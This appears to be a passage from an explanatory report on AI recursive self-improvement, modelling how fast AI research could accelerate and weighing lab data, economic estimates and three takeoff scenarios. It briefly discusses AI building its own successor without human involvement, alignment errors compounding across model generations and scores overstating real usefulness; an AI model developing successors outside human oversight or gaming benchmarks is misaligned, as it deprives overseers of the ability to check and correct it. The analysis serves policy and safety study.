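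Progress in drug discovery and policy analysis would hardly speed up AI development. Revenue from a new medicine could pay for computers, but the amount would be relatively small. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, will put roughly $205 billion into AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026. A medicine that earned $2 billion a year would cover only about 1% of that. A better estimate of how minimum wages affect employment doesn't improve an AI model, though governments do affect AI a great deal, for instance by allowing or blocking data centres.

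The order in which AI automates fields matters less for takeoff than how cheaply developers can check results in the research that improves AI. In machine-learning research, a training run can cost anywhere from a few dollars to millions.

### The software feedback loop

In the software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods used to build AI, without new hardware. Better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software again. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

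Chan and colleagues model what happens once AI does all the research. Each doubling of software quality takes a certain fraction of the time that the previous doubling took:

(1/2) raised to the power λ - β

Here λ (lambda) describes how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress, and β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

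Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, based on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months AI is progressing ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, the same three doublings would take 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 months, and progress would keep slowing.

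These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values at which progress slows down. A λ above 1 is also unusual. It means that doubling the labour more than doubles the pace, but large groups of researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the ratio of λ to β the same would delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months.

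The calculation also leaves out the experiments needed to test each new method.

### When labour grows faster than experiments

Suppose AI labour grows 100-fold while the computing available for experiments grows 3-fold. A 100-fold increase in labour is modest by some estimates. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. The 3-fold increase in computing is close to the yearly growth in AI chips, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 3.3-fold.

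The effect on research depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Below 1, they are complements, and extra ideas mostly wait for computers to test them. If both inputs matter equally at the start, the growth in research output is

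(½ × labour^p + ½ × experiments^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ - 1)/σ.

With labour at 100 and experiments at 3, this gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Relationship | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 52-fold |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 39-fold |
| 1 | Neither | 17-fold |
| 0.7 | Complements | 9.5-fold |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 3-fold |

Even the lowest figure is a large increase, but a single jump is not enough for a self-sustaining takeoff. If the computing for experiments stops growing, a takeoff can continue only if adding labour keeps raising research output. At an elasticity of 0.7, even unlimited labour would raise output only fivefold, while at 2.58 there is no such ceiling.

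Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general condition for takeoff. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the loop can take off as long as extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they are complements, it can take off only if, as software improves, ideas become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

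### Estimates of the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

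They then repeated the analysis, measuring experiments by how many a company could run at close to the size of its largest model instead of by total research computing. Because models grew so quickly, each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was -0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

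The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, it could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

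Which version applies depends on whether small experiments can show what works in large models. If they can't, the 3-fold growth in the example may not allow any additional useful experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the computing used to train leading models. If a full-size experiment needs four times as much computing and the budget only triples, a developer can run a quarter fewer such experiments. AI could remove this bottleneck by getting steadily better at predicting results in large models from small tests. Those tests would then be the machine-learning counterpart of a cell assay that reliably predicts how patients respond.

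Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, which avoids having to estimate the elasticity. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calculation, tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself without more staff or computers, those seven points have to roughly triple research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

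The actual productivity gain per index point appears to be lower than 15%. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Surveyed Anthropic staff reported that a model from this period made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have been about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be lower still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent jump.

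Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the question almost evenly balanced. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do slow the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so less of each gets done.

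Tadepalli estimates a return for capability and one for efficiency, each of which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli's result doesn't contradict the 9% estimate, because it concerns where current trends eventually lead, while the 9% describes the recent past. However, Tadepalli leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so 49% is too high if experiments are a bottleneck.

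### Greenblatt and Clark on automating AI research

Ryan Greenblatt and Jack Clark both think AI could soon do AI research without people. In a spring 2026 Redwood Research article on easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double an earlier estimate. The increase was due to AI's progress on large software projects that are easy and inexpensive to check. He estimates that, at a 50% success rate, AI can complete tasks of this kind about 20 times as long as those it can complete in METR's more general test. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can, in principle, keep working on such a project indefinitely.

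Greenblatt concedes that most research at AI companies isn't easy to check, because it usually needs expensive training runs or good judgement about what to test and how to read the results. The parts that are easy to check include writing a faster version of a fully specified model design, building internal tools and testing prompts on an inexpensive benchmark. But Greenblatt thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly ordinary research, so very fast AI engineers with moderate judgement could speed it up considerably. At the current rate, it seems to Greenblatt that AI is at least several years away from matching the judgement of the best human researchers.

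In the May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is one of Chan's co-authors. Clark's estimate may be higher than Greenblatt's partly because being able to build one successor is a lower standard than automating all AI research.

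Clark's main argument is that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, find what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program shows how quickly AI is improving at this engineering. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

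Most of Clark's evidence comes from tasks with a clear score. Clark acknowledges that one of them, writing fast code for AI chips, suits AI unusually well because the results are easy to check, and that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. The later experiments, in which agents failed to invent a strong training method or answer open research questions, suggest that this limitation matters. If new ideas are as rare as Clark thinks, AI could still speed up research a great deal by doing everything else, but it would have to do the experiments too.

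### Whether isolated AI can improve at everything

Even if AI research becomes fully automated, AI might improve only at some kinds of work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that an AI system confined to a data centre would get better at whatever it could measure there, and would only appear to be approaching superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

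Reed starts from the idea that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers leave behind code, which is the work itself, but most other work leaves behind only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. For example, Reed says Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't a strong player.

Reed answers three objections:

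- AI could learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that for many tasks no usable examples exist, and learning a thousand times more efficiently from nothing still produces nothing.
- AI could practise in simulations. But it can't tell whether a simulation is accurate without access to the real task. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices.
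- Developers could build AI that keeps learning after it leaves the data centre. Reed thinks they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which way of learning works best.

Reed also points out that scores can overstate usefulness even in programming. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Scores would probably be more misleading for running a company or negotiating a treaty, because computers can't check that work by running it as they can with code.

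Reed's argument is strongest for work whose results depend on other people's choices and weaker where general knowledge already carries over. For example, Co-Scientist suggested drugs that blocked scarring in liver cells, although a laboratory had to test them. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Reed's third reply gives a reason to think this discovery is less likely but doesn't rule it out, because mathematics, programming and games may be varied enough to test such a method.

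The isolation is also a choice, because AI companies can sell their systems widely, buy data or start their own businesses to get practice in the real world. Reed expects them to do so, field by field, and thinks this will take time and money. Reed's argument is therefore about how quickly AI becomes good at everything, and Reed doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible.

### Broad automation instead of research

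Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written when GPT-4.5 was a current model, makes an economic case for a gradual takeoff. It estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of American labour productivity growth since 1988. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI companies should earn far more from automating ordinary work than from automating research.

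The article also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks. Its authors judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and running equipment. By the time AI can do all of them, it should already be able to do most other jobs, so people would notice large changes in employment well before any explosion in science.

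Epoch AI cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, a software-only takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no good estimate for AI research itself, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it.

The argument about jobs fits medicine much better than machine learning, where nearly all the work happens on computers. AI has also taken over programming at AI companies faster than many other kinds of office work. The economic argument is sounder, but it is about where AI creates value, and a small research sector could still determine how fast AI improves, just as a small share of a company's staff may design all its products.

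### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic reports the largest gains, in figures it published in June 2026 and that appear in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the real gain.

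By Amdahl's law, if coding took a quarter of a project's time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole project only 1.28 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a more relevant figure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But this share measures how much work people delegate, not how quickly the models improve as a result.

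Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed a human.

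The company also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six months may be too short to tell a real 30% acceleration from chance. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The report's assessment also drew on interviews with only 12 senior managers and specialists.

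Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different account in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 30. According to Mint, he attributed the company's faster development and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop its successors. Google had released several more Gemini models since the October report, so the effect may have grown. But Mint reports no measurement of it, and Kavukcuoglu has commercial reasons to describe the company's progress this way.

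The two accounts can also both be true. AI could contribute much to each new model while progress stays at its old pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to report its spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, along with the resulting gains. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what AI companies spend on running AI for research.

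### Three possible takeoffs

A fast, general takeoff requires AI to do nearly all AI research and to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Small experiments also have to predict what works in large models, unless labour can replace experiments in some other way. The resulting skills then have to carry over to work that nobody can score quickly, unless AI can learn that work from very few real examples.

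Governments and safety researchers would then have little time to react. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a law that took two years to pass would come after the speed-up. At that pace, AI would advance as much during a one-year study of a model's safety as it previously did in ten years. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare. They suggest requiring companies to report how much research AI does, having independent experts test models before companies use them internally, and possibly limiting how much capabilities can grow in a given period.

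Small failures in alignment could also build up over many generations of AI. Clark gives the example of a method that works 99.9% of the time. If each generation inherits the errors of the one before, reliability falls to 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Catching and correcting errors between generations would prevent this, but the checks would have to keep up with rapidly improving AI.

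A fast takeoff confined to checkable work requires much less than a broad one. AI would have to speed up the parts of AI research that have a clear score, while its skills carried over poorly to other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. This scenario best fits the record so far, since progress has been rapid in mathematics and software and much slower elsewhere, but nobody has shown that AI can keep accelerating its own development this way.

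Such a takeoff might also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making models cheaper to run, than with new model designs. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost $50 each. If AI makes one part free, the total cost halves, but any further savings have to come from the other part. Progress would then slow until AI could improve that part too.

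Safety research would also progress unevenly, with quick gains on benchmarks and little progress on questions that benchmarks don't measure. Developers might then have excellent safety scores for systems they understand poorly. Governments would face rapid change in fields such as cyber security, while evidence for policy would still take years to collect. Impressive results in mathematics might also make officials too willing to trust unchecked AI advice on medicine or the economy.

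The gap could be dangerous in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. But if AI were far beyond people in only a few fields, society would have more time to adapt in the rest.

A gradual takeoff requires only one lasting bottleneck. Labour and experiments could be complements, some research tasks could remain hard to automate, or AI could depend on slow practice in the real world, as Reed expects. Politics could also slow the growth of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

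Safety researchers could then study each generation of AI before the next arrived, and governments could see the effects on employment and properly test some policies before deciding what to do. But even the recent pace is fast for a government. AI went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about 16 months, less time than it takes to run many drug trials or measure the effects of a minimum wage increase.
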